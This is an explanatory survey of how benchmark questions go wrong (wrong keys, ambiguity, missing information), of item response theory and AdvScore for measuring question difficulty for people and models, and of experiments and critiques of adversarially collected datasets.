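*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) gives examples of two of these faults. A question that asks for the covariance of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (2, 3, 4, 5), a measure of how the two sets of numbers vary together, is ambiguous because the answer is 1.25 if they are treated as a whole population and 1.67 if they are treated as a sample. A question that asks how far a car travels if it accelerates steadily from rest lacks information because it gives neither the acceleration nor the time.

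The same dataset often contains several of these faults. Northcutt and colleagues had five people review each flagged example in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and confirmed 2,916 errors. In 49 percent of these, most of the five agreed that a different label was right, as with a wrong answer key. In 20 percent they found that both labels fit, so there were two right answers. In 10 percent they found that neither fit, and in the remaining 21 percent they reached no majority.

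Agreement on a rival answer is a good reason to suspect the key, but it can also come from a shared mistake. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) describes a hand check of three suspicious questions from a test of advanced science. Only one had independent evidence that its key was wrong. Another was ambiguous, and the third listed the same wrong option twice, which need not affect the right answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar check of statistics exams, covering every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. Two had wrong keys, including one that listed three sampling methods in the wrong order. The others were hard or depended on an image or another question that the models could not see.

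An even spread of answers can also be misread. *Are Agents Ready to Teach?* (2026) gives a constructed example in which students choose among four descriptions of the bug in a short program that computes factorials. Their answers are spread almost evenly, which makes all the options look plausible, but two options describe the same bug in different words and a third names another real bug. Stating which inputs the program has to handle leaves only one right answer.

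When people say they can't tell, information is probably missing. Parrish and colleagues found about 2,000 image-label pairs for which "unable to tell" was the most common response. One paired the label "physician" with a picture of people in white coats, which other professions also wear. Responses also depend on who is asked. For one picture, 92 percent of the American raters accepted the label "bird", while 86 percent of the Indian raters were unsure.

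Ordinary people's doubts are little help with specialist questions. *The Illusion of Robustness* notes that nonspecialists usually lack the background to judge whether such a question is ambiguous. Someone has to work out the answer or look it up, and others should be able to check the result, as they can with Lowen's model of the pyramids.

Finding a correct answer may not settle how to read the question. After Lowen's success, a Harvard graduate student argued that the answer to the pyramid question could also be eight, if one pyramid went inside the other. A spokesman for the testing company conceded that this was also correct, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Student Finds Third PSAT Answer*, but the company gave no credit for it. Wainer, Wadkins and Rogers (1983) concluded in *Was There One Distractor Too Many?* that the circle question was arguably ambiguous because it did not specify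 a frame of reference. The small circle turns four times relative to the page but only three times relative to the line joining the two centers, a difference almost nobody had noticed.

The circle question also shows the risk of deleting joint failures automatically. Suppose nearly all people and models answer 3. With the original key of 3, the question passes the check, although the key is wrong under the ordinary reading. If someone adds 4 to the options and corrects the key to 4, nearly everyone fails, and the rule deletes a question that is now sound. A collector with plenty of questions may accept that loss. Otherwise, collectors should inspect questions that both people and models fail, and keep those whose keys are supported by a solution that others can check.

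## Measuring difficulty for people and for models with item response theory

The Bayes calculation gave the whole panel a single failure rate, but exam makers also consider which people failed. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing, accounts for this. Researchers use it to estimate each answerer's skill and each question's difficulty together, based on a record of who answered what correctly. *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory* (2016) made an early case for applying IRT to language systems, partly because it puts systems and people on the same scale.

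### Skill, difficulty and discriminability

The two-parameter model describes a question by its difficulty, d, and its discriminability, a. If a person or a model has skill s, the chance of a correct answer is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(s − d)))

The probability of a correct answer is the logistic function of a(s − d), where s is the answerer's skill, d is the question's difficulty, and a is its discriminability. This function is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. An answerer whose skill equals the difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly. Discriminability determines how quickly that chance changes as skill moves away from that point.

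| Discriminability | Skill 1 below difficulty | Skill equal to difficulty | Skill 1 above difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| 3 | 5% | 50% | 95% |

A program searches for the skills, difficulties and discriminabilities that make the recorded answers most probable. Only the differences between skill and difficulty affect the result, so researchers usually set the average of the skills to about 0 and their standard deviation to about 1.

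*Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (Sung, Gor and colleagues, 2025) uses the country and the American state named Georgia to explain why raw success rates can mislead. "What is a capital of Georgia?" has two correct answers, Atlanta and Tbilisi. "Who founded Tbilisi?" has only one, which few people know. Suppose the answer key for the first question lists only Atlanta, and half of a group gives that answer. Suppose also that the group includes many history students, so half of it knows who founded Tbilisi. Both questions then have a success rate of 50 percent.

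The difference appears when the group is split by skill. On the ambiguous question, the stronger and weaker halves might each score 50 percent, because knowing more does not help anyone guess which Georgia the writer meant. On the question about the founder, the stronger half might score 90 percent and the weaker half 10 percent. If the two halves have skills of 1 and −1, the fitted discriminability is 0 for the ambiguous question and about 2.2 for the founder question.

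### Building AdvScore

Sung, Gor and colleagues used the two-parameter model to build AdvScore, a three-part score for questions written to be hard for models and easy for people.

The main part is the margin between skilled people and skilled models. The team takes the people whose estimated skill is above the average for people and calculates their mean skill. It does the same for the models. It then puts both means into the formula for the question and subtracts:

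margin = p(skilled people) − p(skilled models)

The team then divides the margin by 1 + disagreement, a discount meant to penalize ambiguous questions. To measure disagreement, the team calculates each expert's chance of answering correctly and takes the average distance of these chances from their mean. Experts are the people at least one standard deviation above the average.

Finally, a question earns a bonus for separating strong answerers from weak ones. The bonus depends on the question's Fisher information, which measures how precisely an answer to the question reveals the answerer's skill. At skill s, the information is a²p(1 − p). It is greatest where p is 50 percent, since an answer reveals little if the outcome was nearly certain beforehand. The team adds up the information over all possible skills, and the total turns out to be the discriminability itself. The slope of the curve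 is dp/ds = a·p(1 − p), so

total information = ∫ a²p(1 − p) ds = a ∫ (dp/ds) ds = a × (1 − 0) = a

The last step holds because p rises from 0 to 1 when a is positive. The team turns the total into a number between 0 and 1, and the bonus is therefore 1 − e^(−a). The full score is

AdvScore = margin ÷ (1 + disagreement) × (1 + bonus)

Suppose skilled people have a skill of 1, skilled models have a skill of 0, and a question has difficulty 0.5, discriminability 1 and disagreement 0.1.

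1. The chance of a correct answer is 62.2 percent for the people and 37.8 percent for the models, so the margin is 0.245.
2. Dividing by 1.1 leaves 0.223.
3. The bonus is 1 − e^(−1) = 0.632, and multiplying by 1.632 gives about 0.36.

Because the bonus multiplies the margin, a question that separates strong from weak answerers scores zero if people and models are equally likely to get it right. The bonus can at most double the score. A dataset's AdvScore is the average score of its questions.

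### How 399 questions became 182

The AdvScore trivia set came from the 2023 competition. Its writers submitted 399 questions, and 182 remain in the final set. The editors looked for factual errors, missing details, matters of opinion and questions with several acceptable answers, and they could suggest repairs. For example, a question about Columbus's "most famous" ship becomes answerable if it instead asks which of his ships supplied the timber for a fort in Haiti.

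Players could also flag problems, and the team excluded any question that an editor or player considered unnatural or ambiguous. The contest used 184 questions, so nearly all the removals apparently happened before the players saw any questions. People made these decisions by reading the questions, while the team used AdvScore to award the writers' prizes.

In the final set, 57 questions require combining clues that are familiar separately, and 50 require several steps of reasoning. One of the higher-scoring questions, at 0.27, asks which play results from taking four away from "a group including Barnard and Smith". Barnard and Smith are two of the women's colleges known as the Seven Sisters, so the answer is Chekhov's *Three Sisters*.

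### Four datasets compared

The team compared this set with three others for which it had human answers. TrickMe consists of the Quizbowl questions that Wallace and colleagues had collected. FM2 contains true-or-false statements that people wrote to deceive other players in a game. Bamboogle contains questions that join two facts, such as one asking for the father of the father of psychoanalysis.

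| Dataset | Margin | Disagreement | Bonus | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvScore trivia set | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| FM2 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 | −0.21 |

A negative score means that skilled models did better than skilled people. The paper's text gives TrickMe's margin as 0.13, but only the 0.09 in its table is consistent with the final score. The team reports 9,347 human responses and ten models in all, but the response count is doubtful because the text also mentions 10,391 for Bamboogle alone.

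The team recalculated the datasets' scores with the models available in each year from 2020 to 2024. TrickMe had the highest score in 2020, but its score then fell sharply. FM2 and Bamboogle have had negative scores since 2022. The AdvScore trivia set's score declined least and was the highest in 2024. The team attributes Bamboogle's decline to its simple questions and its reliance on the single trick of joining two facts.

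This is good evidence that questions written against old models stop being hard, which the quiz contests had also suggested. It is weaker evidence that the new trivia set is better made, because its writers competed for prizes based on the same score the team used for the comparison. They also wrote it in 2023, so its scores for 2020 to 2022 measure its questions against models that were already out of date. The newest models in the comparison are from 2024, and the set may well be much easier for those of late 2026.

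The human participants also differed between datasets, with experienced quiz players answering the TrickMe questions and 165 crowd workers answering Bamboogle's. "Skilled" only means above average among those who took part, so a team of quiz players might have turned Bamboogle's negative margin positive without any change to the questions.

### One difficulty for two kinds of answerer

The two-parameter model cannot represent a question that is easy for people and hard for models, because it gives each question a single difficulty that applies to everyone. The predicted chance of a correct answer always rises with skill, so the group with the higher estimated skill has the better chance on every question in the dataset. The margin is therefore positive on every question if skilled people have a higher estimated skill than skilled models, and negative on every question if they have a lower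 one.

The team reports that all 182 questions in its trivia set have a positive AdvScore. Every score is positive because the people have higher estimated skill than the models, so the result is not separate evidence about each question. The size of the score still varies with a question's difficulty and discriminability.

One Bamboogle question asks for the founding date of the university where plutonium was discovered. About 45 percent of people and 17 percent of models answered it correctly, yet the question's AdvScore is −0.365. The paper takes this as a reason to distrust raw success rates. More likely, models did better than people on Bamboogle overall, so the formula could not give any of its questions a positive margin. However, one FM2 question has a margin of 0.02 even though that dataset's average is negative, so the team may have used different samples of people or models for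 some calculations.

AdvScore is therefore more useful for comparing datasets than for choosing individual questions. To choose questions, a collector would want to estimate separate difficulties for people and for models. Exam designers do something similar when they check whether a question is harder for one group than for another of equal skill, a difference they call differential item functioning. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) looks for questions that don't fit with the rest of a test, but doesn't address such group differences.

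The discount is also flawed because it measures how much the experts' predicted chances differ, and in this model those chances differ only because the experts' skills do. On a completely ambiguous question, with a discriminability of 0, every expert has a predicted chance of 50 percent, so there is no disagreement and no discount. A sharply discriminating question whose difficulty falls in the middle of the experts' range gets a large discount. The four datasets fit this pattern. Disagreement is lowest in FM2, which has the smallest bonus, and highest in the two datasets with the largest bonuses.

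In practice the discount is also small. Another question asks for the color of the sky in Aivazovsky's painting *The Ninth Wave*. The recorded answer is orange, but the sky has several colors. Two thirds of people and 8 percent of models gave the recorded answer. The paper attributes the question's modest AdvScore of 0.188 to ambiguity, measured by a disagreement of 0.106, but without the discount the score would have been only 0.208.

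### Questions that everyone fails

*Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory* notes that a question all systems fail, or all pass, gives no useful information about them. Even so, a discriminability near 0 is a poor fit for a question that everyone fails, because in the two-parameter model a discriminability of 0 gives everyone a 50 percent chance of answering correctly.

Suppose eight human teams with skill 1 and ten models with skill 0 all miss a question. With a discriminability of 0, each has a 50 percent chance of missing, so the probability that all 18 miss is 0.5¹⁸, or about 1 in 262,000. With a difficulty of 4 and a discriminability of 1, each team misses 95 percent of the time and each model 98 percent, so the probability that all 18 miss is about 57 percent. The program will therefore estimate a very high difficulty, whether the answer key is wrong or the answer is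 just obscure. The AdvScore team's version assumes in advance that most difficulties are near 0, which would make the estimate less extreme but still positive.

With these values, the question's AdvScore is about 0.05, too low to raise the dataset's average. That is reasonable, because the score is meant to reward a gap between people and models. But the score can't show why everyone failed. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* illustrates its method with a question that no person or model answered correctly, and treats the low AdvScore as confirmation that the question is ambiguous. The question about Real Madrid's shirts, which no person or model answered correctly either, would get a similar score even though it is clear.

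The trivia set probably contains many such cases. By one count, no team or machine correctly answered 73 of the 184 contest questions, and only about two questions were removed from the set after that stage. All the remaining questions have a positive score.

A question that a few people answer correctly, regardless of skill, causes a different problem because its estimated difficulty is unstable. Suppose 20 percent of people answer correctly at every skill level, perhaps because the question is ambiguous and one in five happens to choose the reading used in the answer key. The curve must then be almost flat at 20 percent, so a × (s − d) must stay near −1.39, and the difficulty is roughly 1.39 ÷ a. An estimated discriminability of 0.1 gives a difficulty of 14, while 0.01 gives 139. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns of this instability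 in results for school and college subjects, where a single such question can dominate a subject's average difficulty.

### A limit on the chance of success

The two-parameter curve always approaches 100 percent for a sufficiently skilled answerer, but no amount of skill helps with a wrong key. Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues, in *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative* (2021), therefore added a third number to each question, its feasibility, λ:

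p = λ ÷ (1 + e^(−a(s − d)))

Feasibility, written λ, lies between 0 and 1 and caps everyone's chance of answering correctly. In the paper's example, the question is "who was the first president" and the recorded answer is Rajendra Prasad of India. Even an excellent player has to guess which country the writer meant. If three in ten strong players guess India, λ is about 0.3, and the curve of success against skill levels off at about 30 percent.

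Rodriguez and colleagues tried this on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which a system answers a question by selecting words from a passage. They used 161 systems' answers to 11,873 questions. One question, which no system got right, asked for two types of Turing machine, a theoretical model of a computer. The passage lists six types, but the key accepts only one pair. Their item response model assigned the question a feasibility of 0, and a reader can confirm that the question is faulty.

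It worked much less well on a question about the reform that followed the Nice Treaty. Only one of the 161 systems exactly matched the key, which was an overlong phrase, but that match was enough to give the question a feasibility of 0.995. The model's estimates therefore indicated a sound, hard question, even though its key had a fault similar to that of the other question's key.

Even the result for the Turing machines depends partly on an assumption. If nobody answers a question, either a feasibility of 0 or an enormous difficulty would explain the result equally well. The program's estimate favors low feasibility because Rodriguez and colleagues assumed in advance that every feasibility was equally likely and that extreme difficulties were unlikely. Questions on which success rises with skill and then levels off well below 100 percent give better evidence of low feasibility. Detecting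 that leveling off requires answerers with more than enough skill for the question, and a quiz with eight teams may have none.

Adding a feasibility parameter also makes the model more likely to fit noise in the data. In one comparison of ways to rank systems, Rodriguez and colleagues returned to the two-parameter version because adding feasibility gave worse results. AdvScore leaves feasibility to later work and relies on its discount.

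Negative discriminability, which means that stronger systems do worse on a question, was a useful warning sign of faults. Exam makers look for similar negative correlations. Rodriguez and colleagues read 60 questions from six groups and found far more faults among those with negative values than among those that were just very difficult. In the most extreme case, the question asked why demand for rentals fell, but the passage says that the number of good rental units fell. Three of the researchers agreed only modestly on which questions were faulty, scoring 0.344 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

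The AdvScore team's version lacks this warning because it requires every discriminability to be positive. If weak players answer a question better than strong ones do, its fitted curve must be nearly flat.

### The 2026 audit

The largest test of such methods used only models. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) collected answers from 114 models to 20,986 questions in seven benchmarks. Most of the questions require choosing the better of two responses to a request, and the rest are multiple-choice questions in mathematics and science.

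Before fitting anything, Land and Bikel removed 1,685 questions on which all 108 general-purpose models gave the same answer. (The other six models only score responses.) That shared answer matched the key on most of these questions but differed from it on 27, which Land and Bikel read themselves. They judged that the key was wrong on 22, that the choice was a matter of taste on the other five, and that none was simply too hard.

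Joint failure pointed to a fault every time, partly because the questions offered only two responses. A model that doesn't know which response is better will still agree with the key half the time, so if 108 models all choose the other one, something is attracting them to it. In a trivia contest with open answers, however, everyone can miss a question simply because nobody knows the answer.

Fifteen of the 27 also come from one part of a benchmark called RM-Bench, which pairs a very short preferred response with a long rejected one to test whether style sways models. Some of the short responses are useless. For example, when asked for an escargot recipe, the preferred response summarizes it in one sentence, while the rejected one gives quantities and an oven temperature. Four more are versions of a single fraction problem, where the verdict is debatable because the preferred solutions miscopy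 the fraction but still reach the right result, 29/19.

For the questions on which the AI models differed, Land and Bikel used a four-parameter item response model. It puts a ceiling on the chance of a correct answer, like feasibility, and a floor under it to allow for lucky guesses. They fitted each question twice, once with the ceiling at 100 percent and once at 0. If the second fit explained the answers better, stronger models were less likely to match the answer key, and Land and Bikel listed the question as suspect.

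The list had 874 questions. Another model, GPT-5.4, weighed the arguments other models gave for each answer and judged the answer key wrong for 95 percent of the 200 most suspicious questions, not counting matters of taste. Land and Bikel reviewed many of the top cases by hand and found that GPT-5.4 caught many faults but sometimes judged a key correct when the choice was a matter of taste.

| Way of ranking suspects | Wrong keys among the top 200 |
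|---|---|
| Comparing the two ceilings | 95% |
| Counting how many of the ten strongest models reject the key | 91.5% |
| Low discriminability in the two-parameter model | 72.5% |

The two-parameter model helps find faulty questions, and simply counting the best models' answers works nearly as well as the most elaborate method. With seven models instead of 114, the share of the 100 most suspect questions that had wrong answer keys fell from 98 to 71 percent. AdvScore used only ten models.

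Land and Bikel's method also flagged six of 165 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They assumed the answer keys for these six were right because two independent experts had answered each question correctly. The weaker models had apparently guessed at random, while the stronger ones chose the same plausible wrong option. A wrong key produces the same pattern, so Land and Bikel use the flags to choose which questions a person should read, and don't change any key based on the statistics.

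## Controlled experiments on questions written against a model

Adversarial VQA and AdVQA differ in their images, live models, pay and checking, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the live model. Several research groups have held most of these things fixed in experiments on text tasks. The models in those experiments date from about 2016 to 2021 and needed thousands of training examples for each task, so the findings about training may not apply to today's general-purpose models.

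### Writers assigned at random

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly divided crowd workers into three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool a similar model called ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions without a live model. All three groups saw the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article. For each passage, a worker wrote five questions and highlighted the answers in the text. Everyone earned 75 cents per passage, and workers with a live model earned another 15 cents for each question that fooled it. The study took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced more than 150,000 questions.

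A live model can affect a dataset because people may write different questions when they are trying to fool it, and because the collector then keeps only the questions that succeeded. To separate these effects, Kaushik and colleagues built three training sets of 11,300 questions each. The first contained the questions that had fooled BERT. The second was drawn at random from everything the BERT group had written, and the third at random from the questions of the group without a model, with the same number of questions about each passage as in the first set.

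They trained three models on each set, then tested the models on twelve question sets from other sources and on three adversarial sets from *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020). The table shows the average percentage of answers that exactly matched the answer key.

| Training questions | BERT, outside tests | RoBERTa, outside tests | ELECTRA, outside tests | BERT, adversarial tests | RoBERTa, adversarial tests | ELECTRA, adversarial tests |
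|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those that fooled BERT | 23.4 | 38.0 | 29.5 | 16.9 | 32.8 | 20.6 |
| Random ones from the same writers | 30.2 | 42.6 | 34.5 | 19.5 | 33.5 | 24.0 |
| Written without a live model | 33.2 | 43.9 | 35.9 | 17.7 | 24.3 | 20.6 |

On the outside tests, BERT scored almost 10 points lower after training on questions that had fooled the model than after training on ordinary ones. About 7 points of the drop came from keeping only the questions that fooled the model, and 3 came from people writing differently when they had a live model. The other two models show the same pattern. On the adversarial tests, too, all three models did best with the random selection. Trying to fool a model evidently led people to write some useful questions, but discarding the failed attempts made the training data worse.

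BERT's deficit on the outside tests fell from 10 points to 6 when Kaushik and colleagues added the new questions to the 23,100 that the live models had originally trained on. One of the twelve outside tests, DROP, was also written against a live model, and RoBERTa did much better on it after adversarial training. Without DROP, the outside results for adversarial questions would be slightly worse.

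The writers' choices explain some of this. In samples of 1,130 questions, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 103 of the questions written to fool BERT and 50 of the questions that did fool it. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so writers asked about them less often, and keeping only the questions that fooled it then cut the number by about half. Some writers also ignored instructions not to ask about the passage as a text. One asked for the number that is one less than the largest number in the passage.

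Because the assignment was random, the differences between groups are good evidence of cause and effect. But the live model came with a monetary bonus, so the experiment cannot show how much of the change in the questions was due to the bonus.

### Live models of different strength

Bartolo and colleagues changed the live model while keeping the task the same. Crowd workers wrote reading comprehension questions against BiDAF, an older neural network, then against BERT and RoBERTa. For each model, they wrote 12,000 questions that fooled it. Three other people then tried to answer each question intended for the validation and test sets. If none of them gave the writer's answer, Bartolo and colleagues removed the question as unanswerable.

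| | BiDAF | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that fooled the live model | 59.4% | 47.1% | 44.0% |
| Fooling questions that none of the three people answered | 12.1% | 14.6% | 17.4% |
| Human score on the remaining test questions | 78.5 | 76.9 | 73.7 |

The human score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, fell as the live model got stronger. In Adversarial VQA, the human score rose from round to round. Retraining had barely helped the models there, so the people writing questions had less reason to make them harder.

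The share of unanswerable questions is close to what the probability argument predicts. Multiplying the first two rows gives the number of unanswerable fooling questions per 100 attempts, which is 7.2 for BiDAF, 6.9 for BERT and 7.6 for RoBERTa. Writers seem to have produced such questions at a nearly constant rate. The stronger models answered more of the other questions correctly, so unanswerable ones made up a larger share of the questions that fooled them. Not all the unanswerable questions were faulty, because three people can miss a sound question. The falling human score on the answerable questions suggests that some sound questions had become harder.

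Bartolo and colleagues retrained each live model ten times with different random seeds. The original models scored zero on exact match for the questions written against them, but the retrained copies averaged 12 percent for BiDAF, 19 percent for BERT and 16 percent for RoBERTa. Retrained copies of AdVQA's model showed the same effect. Bartolo and colleagues suggest using several live models at once, so that fewer questions depend on chance differences in one training run.

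A weak live model was nearly as useful as a strong one for producing training data. After training on 10,000 ordinary questions, RoBERTa scored 22 on the questions written against it. It scored 40 when trained instead on questions written against BiDAF, the weaker model, and 41 when trained on questions written against RoBERTa.

Training on the BiDAF questions also lowered RoBERTa's score on ordinary questions less than training on the RoBERTa questions did. RoBERTa scored 83 on ordinary questions after ordinary training, 80 after training on the BiDAF questions and 72 after training on the RoBERTa questions. When Bartolo and colleagues combined each adversarial set with the full ordinary training set of about 88,000 questions, the drop disappeared. But the BiDAF set was already becoming less useful as a test in 2020. RoBERTa scored 74 on it after training on all the data, 4 points below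 people.

### Twenty rounds on ten passages

In both of those studies, the live model stayed fixed. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) tested whether retraining the live model many times would give better results.

The task was natural language inference, as in ANLI, but with only two labels, for whether or not a statement definitely follows from the passage. Three groups of crowd workers wrote statements for 20 rounds. One group had no live model, another had a fixed RoBERTa, and the third had a RoBERTa that was trained on the group's new examples after every round. Each group wrote 550 statements per round, and three other people labeled each statement without seeing the writer's label. If they disagreed, two more people labeled it, and the statement stayed only if four of the five agreed.

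To make 20 rounds affordable, Wallace and colleagues used only ten passages from old books. For the test, the researchers and several colleagues wrote roughly 1,000 new statements about the same passages without a live model. People labeled 93.2 percent of these statements correctly.

For the first four rounds, the ordinary statements were the best training data. By round 20, RoBERTa scored 84.4 percent when trained on the statements written against the retrained model. It made 26 percent fewer errors than with the ordinary statements, which implies that those gave a score of about 79 percent. Statements written against the fixed live model gave results in between. ALBERT, which nobody had written statements against, showed the same order with smaller differences.

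| | No live model | Fixed live model | Retrained live model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements that passed the check | 7,684 | 7,102 | 6,911 |
| Average words per statement | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Labels a model could guess without the passage | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| ALBERT's score after training | 83.1% | 84.6% | 85.8% |

The statements written against the retrained model were longer and more varied, and their grammar became more complex over the rounds. Each cost about twice as much as an ordinary statement, but Wallace and colleagues calculate that a few of them were still better value than many ordinary ones. Writers fooled the retrained model less often in later rounds, which did not happen in Adversarial VQA. A model has a much better chance to improve when it has hundreds of examples about each of ten passages.

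These results conflict with those of Kaushik and colleagues less than they seem to. The most important difference is that Kaushik and colleagues tested models on questions from other sources, while Wallace and colleagues mainly tested them on the passages used in training. When Wallace and colleagues tried two outside datasets, none of the three kinds of training data changed the model's performance much. They therefore found that adversarial writing covers a small subject more thoroughly, but found no evidence that it helps elsewhere.

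The number of rounds matters too. Kaushik and colleagues ran only one, and ordinary data was also better in the early rounds of the longer study. Wallace and colleagues also trained on every statement that passed the check, whether or not it had fooled the model. In the randomized study, training only on the successful attempts had done the most harm. No experiment described here varies the rounds, the selection and the test separately, so their relative importance is uncertain.

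### What fooling a model took from three writers

Crowd workers' speed and pay are weak evidence of how writers approach the task. Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022), in *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, recorded their own work on 100 questions for a 2022 Dynabench competition. They had postgraduate training in linguistics and language technology. They wrote 49 of the questions alone, 37 in pairs and 14 as a group of three.

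Before other people had checked the questions, the platform counted 47 as fooling the model. The writers thought the platform had missed ten more because its scoring rule accepted any answer that shared enough words with theirs. For example, it accepted the title *Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy* when the right answer was a sequel to that film. The writers set aside two of the 47 as their own mistakes, which left 45 successes.

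Working alone, the writers spent 26 minutes per success. Pairs spent 46 minutes of combined working time and the group of three spent 74, so adding people increased the total working time without reducing the elapsed time much. Before seeing the results, each writer rated how likely every question was to fool the model. Their ratings agreed only weakly to moderately with one another, which may be why the group sessions involved so much debate. Their solo success rate rose from zero in the first session to 61 percent in the fourth, which fits Li and colleagues' suspicion that writers learn a model's weaknesses quickly. The comparison between group sizes is only suggestive because there were so few questions, the pairs changed and assignment wasn't random.

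The most successful tricks used by Romero Diaz and colleagues show that a question can fool a model without testing much. The model tended to give short answers, so they asked for the "full location" of a television plot, and it left out part of the recorded answer. They admit that many of their successful questions were unnatural and probably of little use in practice. A person can answer such a question once they know how much detail is expected, but someone who gave the model's shorter answer would hardly have misunderstood the passage.

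### Is the test fair to the model that writers attacked?

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied what happens when questions written against a model serve as a test. They mostly selected questions with a program, AFLite, because it let them repeat the selection with 18 different models. AFLite trains many simple classifiers on a model's internal representation of the examples, deletes the test examples that most of these classifiers get right, and repeats the process on the rest. They applied it to two datasets of natural language inference and two of commonsense questions.

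Filtering with stronger models produced harder tests. On one of the inference datasets, most models scored between 80 and 90 percent before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45 percent, where guessing would give 33. The ranking of the models also changed depending on which one did the filtering. Some of this was noise, since small differences can reorder models that all score close to chance. But models were at a systematic disadvantage when the filter used the same underlying model as they did. Nearly every model fell several places in that case, and none rose.

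The five people who had labeled the examples also agreed less on those left by stronger models. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these examples were hard, ambiguous or mislabeled. The probability argument would predict this pattern for a procedure that selects examples a model gets wrong and has no human check afterward.

Phang and colleagues had much less evidence about questions written by people, but it supports the same conclusion. On the second and third rounds of ANLI, most models scored about as well as guessing, while RoBERTa, the live model in those rounds, scored markedly below that. A model that lacks skill would score at the level of guessing, and it would fall well below that level only on a test made from its own mistakes. Phang and colleagues therefore recommend comparing many models on such tests instead of judging a test's difficulty by the score of the model it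 was written against.

### The objection to choosing questions by failure

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object to selecting questions because a model fails them. They argue that a benchmark should cover the whole range of skills a task requires. If collectors keep only the questions one model gets wrong, they remove those that test skills it already has, and a later model could lack those skills without scoring lower. The disappearance of "when" questions in the randomized study is a small example. People find questions about dates easy, so requiring that people can answer every question does not bring them back.

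Bowman and Dahl also argue that the selection rewards models for being different instead of better. Suppose two models each miss 100 of 1,000 questions, with 20 misses in common. On a test made from the first model's 100 misses, the first model scores 0 and the second scores 80 percent, although they are equally accurate on the full set. Developers could exploit this by avoiding the first model's training data so that their own model makes different mistakes.

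Their alternative is to write a representative test, check it thoroughly and make it large or difficult enough to distinguish good models. They note that detecting an improvement from 98 to 98.1 percent takes about a hundred times as many examples as detecting one from 80 to 81, and estimate that 500,000 examples with ten labels each would cost more than a million dollars. Writing questions against a live model is attractive because it concentrates effort on questions that current models fail.

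In his later slides, *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, Bowman calls the method "unfixably broken" for making test sets but still recommends it for training and for finding weaknesses. He points out that if collectors selected only questions that a particular person gets wrong, that person would score zero. The live model's score on AdVQA is uninformative for the same reason. The scores of models that nobody wrote the questions against are better evidence of a weakness, although models similar to the live one share some of its disadvantage.

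Bowman also warns that a writer who sees the model's answer can settle a debatable case against the model. Writers in Adversarial VQA could do this because they typed their answer after seeing the model's, whereas writers in *Beat the AI* highlighted theirs before the model responded. Answers from other people reduce this problem but don't remove it if those people are also divided.

Supporters of repeated rounds had anticipated some of these criticisms. When it announced ANLI, Meta AI (2020) argued that benchmarks should not be static targets. Kiela and colleagues accept that collecting only adversarial questions can produce unnatural data, and they recommend also testing models on ordinary examples, preferably naturally occurring ones. They also note that a model may forget what it learned in earlier rounds if writers concentrate on one weakness. They suggest keeping the earlier rounds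 in use, and expect writers to find and correct any remaining bias if the process continues long enough.

Ordinary examples would restore the skills that selection removes, so they address the problem of coverage well. They address fairness less well, because each new round still puts its own live model at a disadvantage. Bowman and Dahl do accept a contest in which people try to fool several models and compare how hard each one is to fool. This avoids the disadvantage because every model faces its own attack. The contest measures how often attacks succeed under equal conditions, and doesn't need a permanent test made of one model's failures.

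### A mathematical model of repeated rounds

*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) analyzes mathematically whether repeated rounds eventually remove a model's errors, using an idealized version of the process with generous assumptions. Every example has one right answer, and some model of the available kind could get them all right. Developers can always train a model whose error rate on the current data is at most a small number ε, say 1 percent. After each round, writers find all of the model's errors. Developers then train the next model on a mix of the original data and the errors from every earlier round. At the end, the models from all the rounds vote on each answer.

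If training were perfect (ε = 0), three rounds would be enough. Each model would avoid all the errors of the earlier ones, so no two would be wrong about the same example, and the majority would always be right.

If the original data is representative and each part of a mixture has equal weight, a short calculation shows that, with imperfect training, three rounds reduce the error to a multiple of ε².

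1. The first model is wrong on at most ε of all examples.
2. Half of the second training set consists of the first model's errors. An overall error rate of ε allows an error rate of up to 2ε on either half. So the second model is wrong on at most 2ε of all examples, and it repeats at most 2ε of the first model's errors, which make up 2ε × ε = 2ε² of all examples.
3. The third training set has three parts, so the third model may be wrong on up to 3ε of each. It shares at most 3ε × ε = 3ε² with the first model and 3ε × 2ε = 6ε² with the second.

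The vote fails only where at least two models are wrong, so its error is at most 2ε² + 3ε² + 6ε² = 11ε². If ε is 1 percent, the bound is 0.11 percent.

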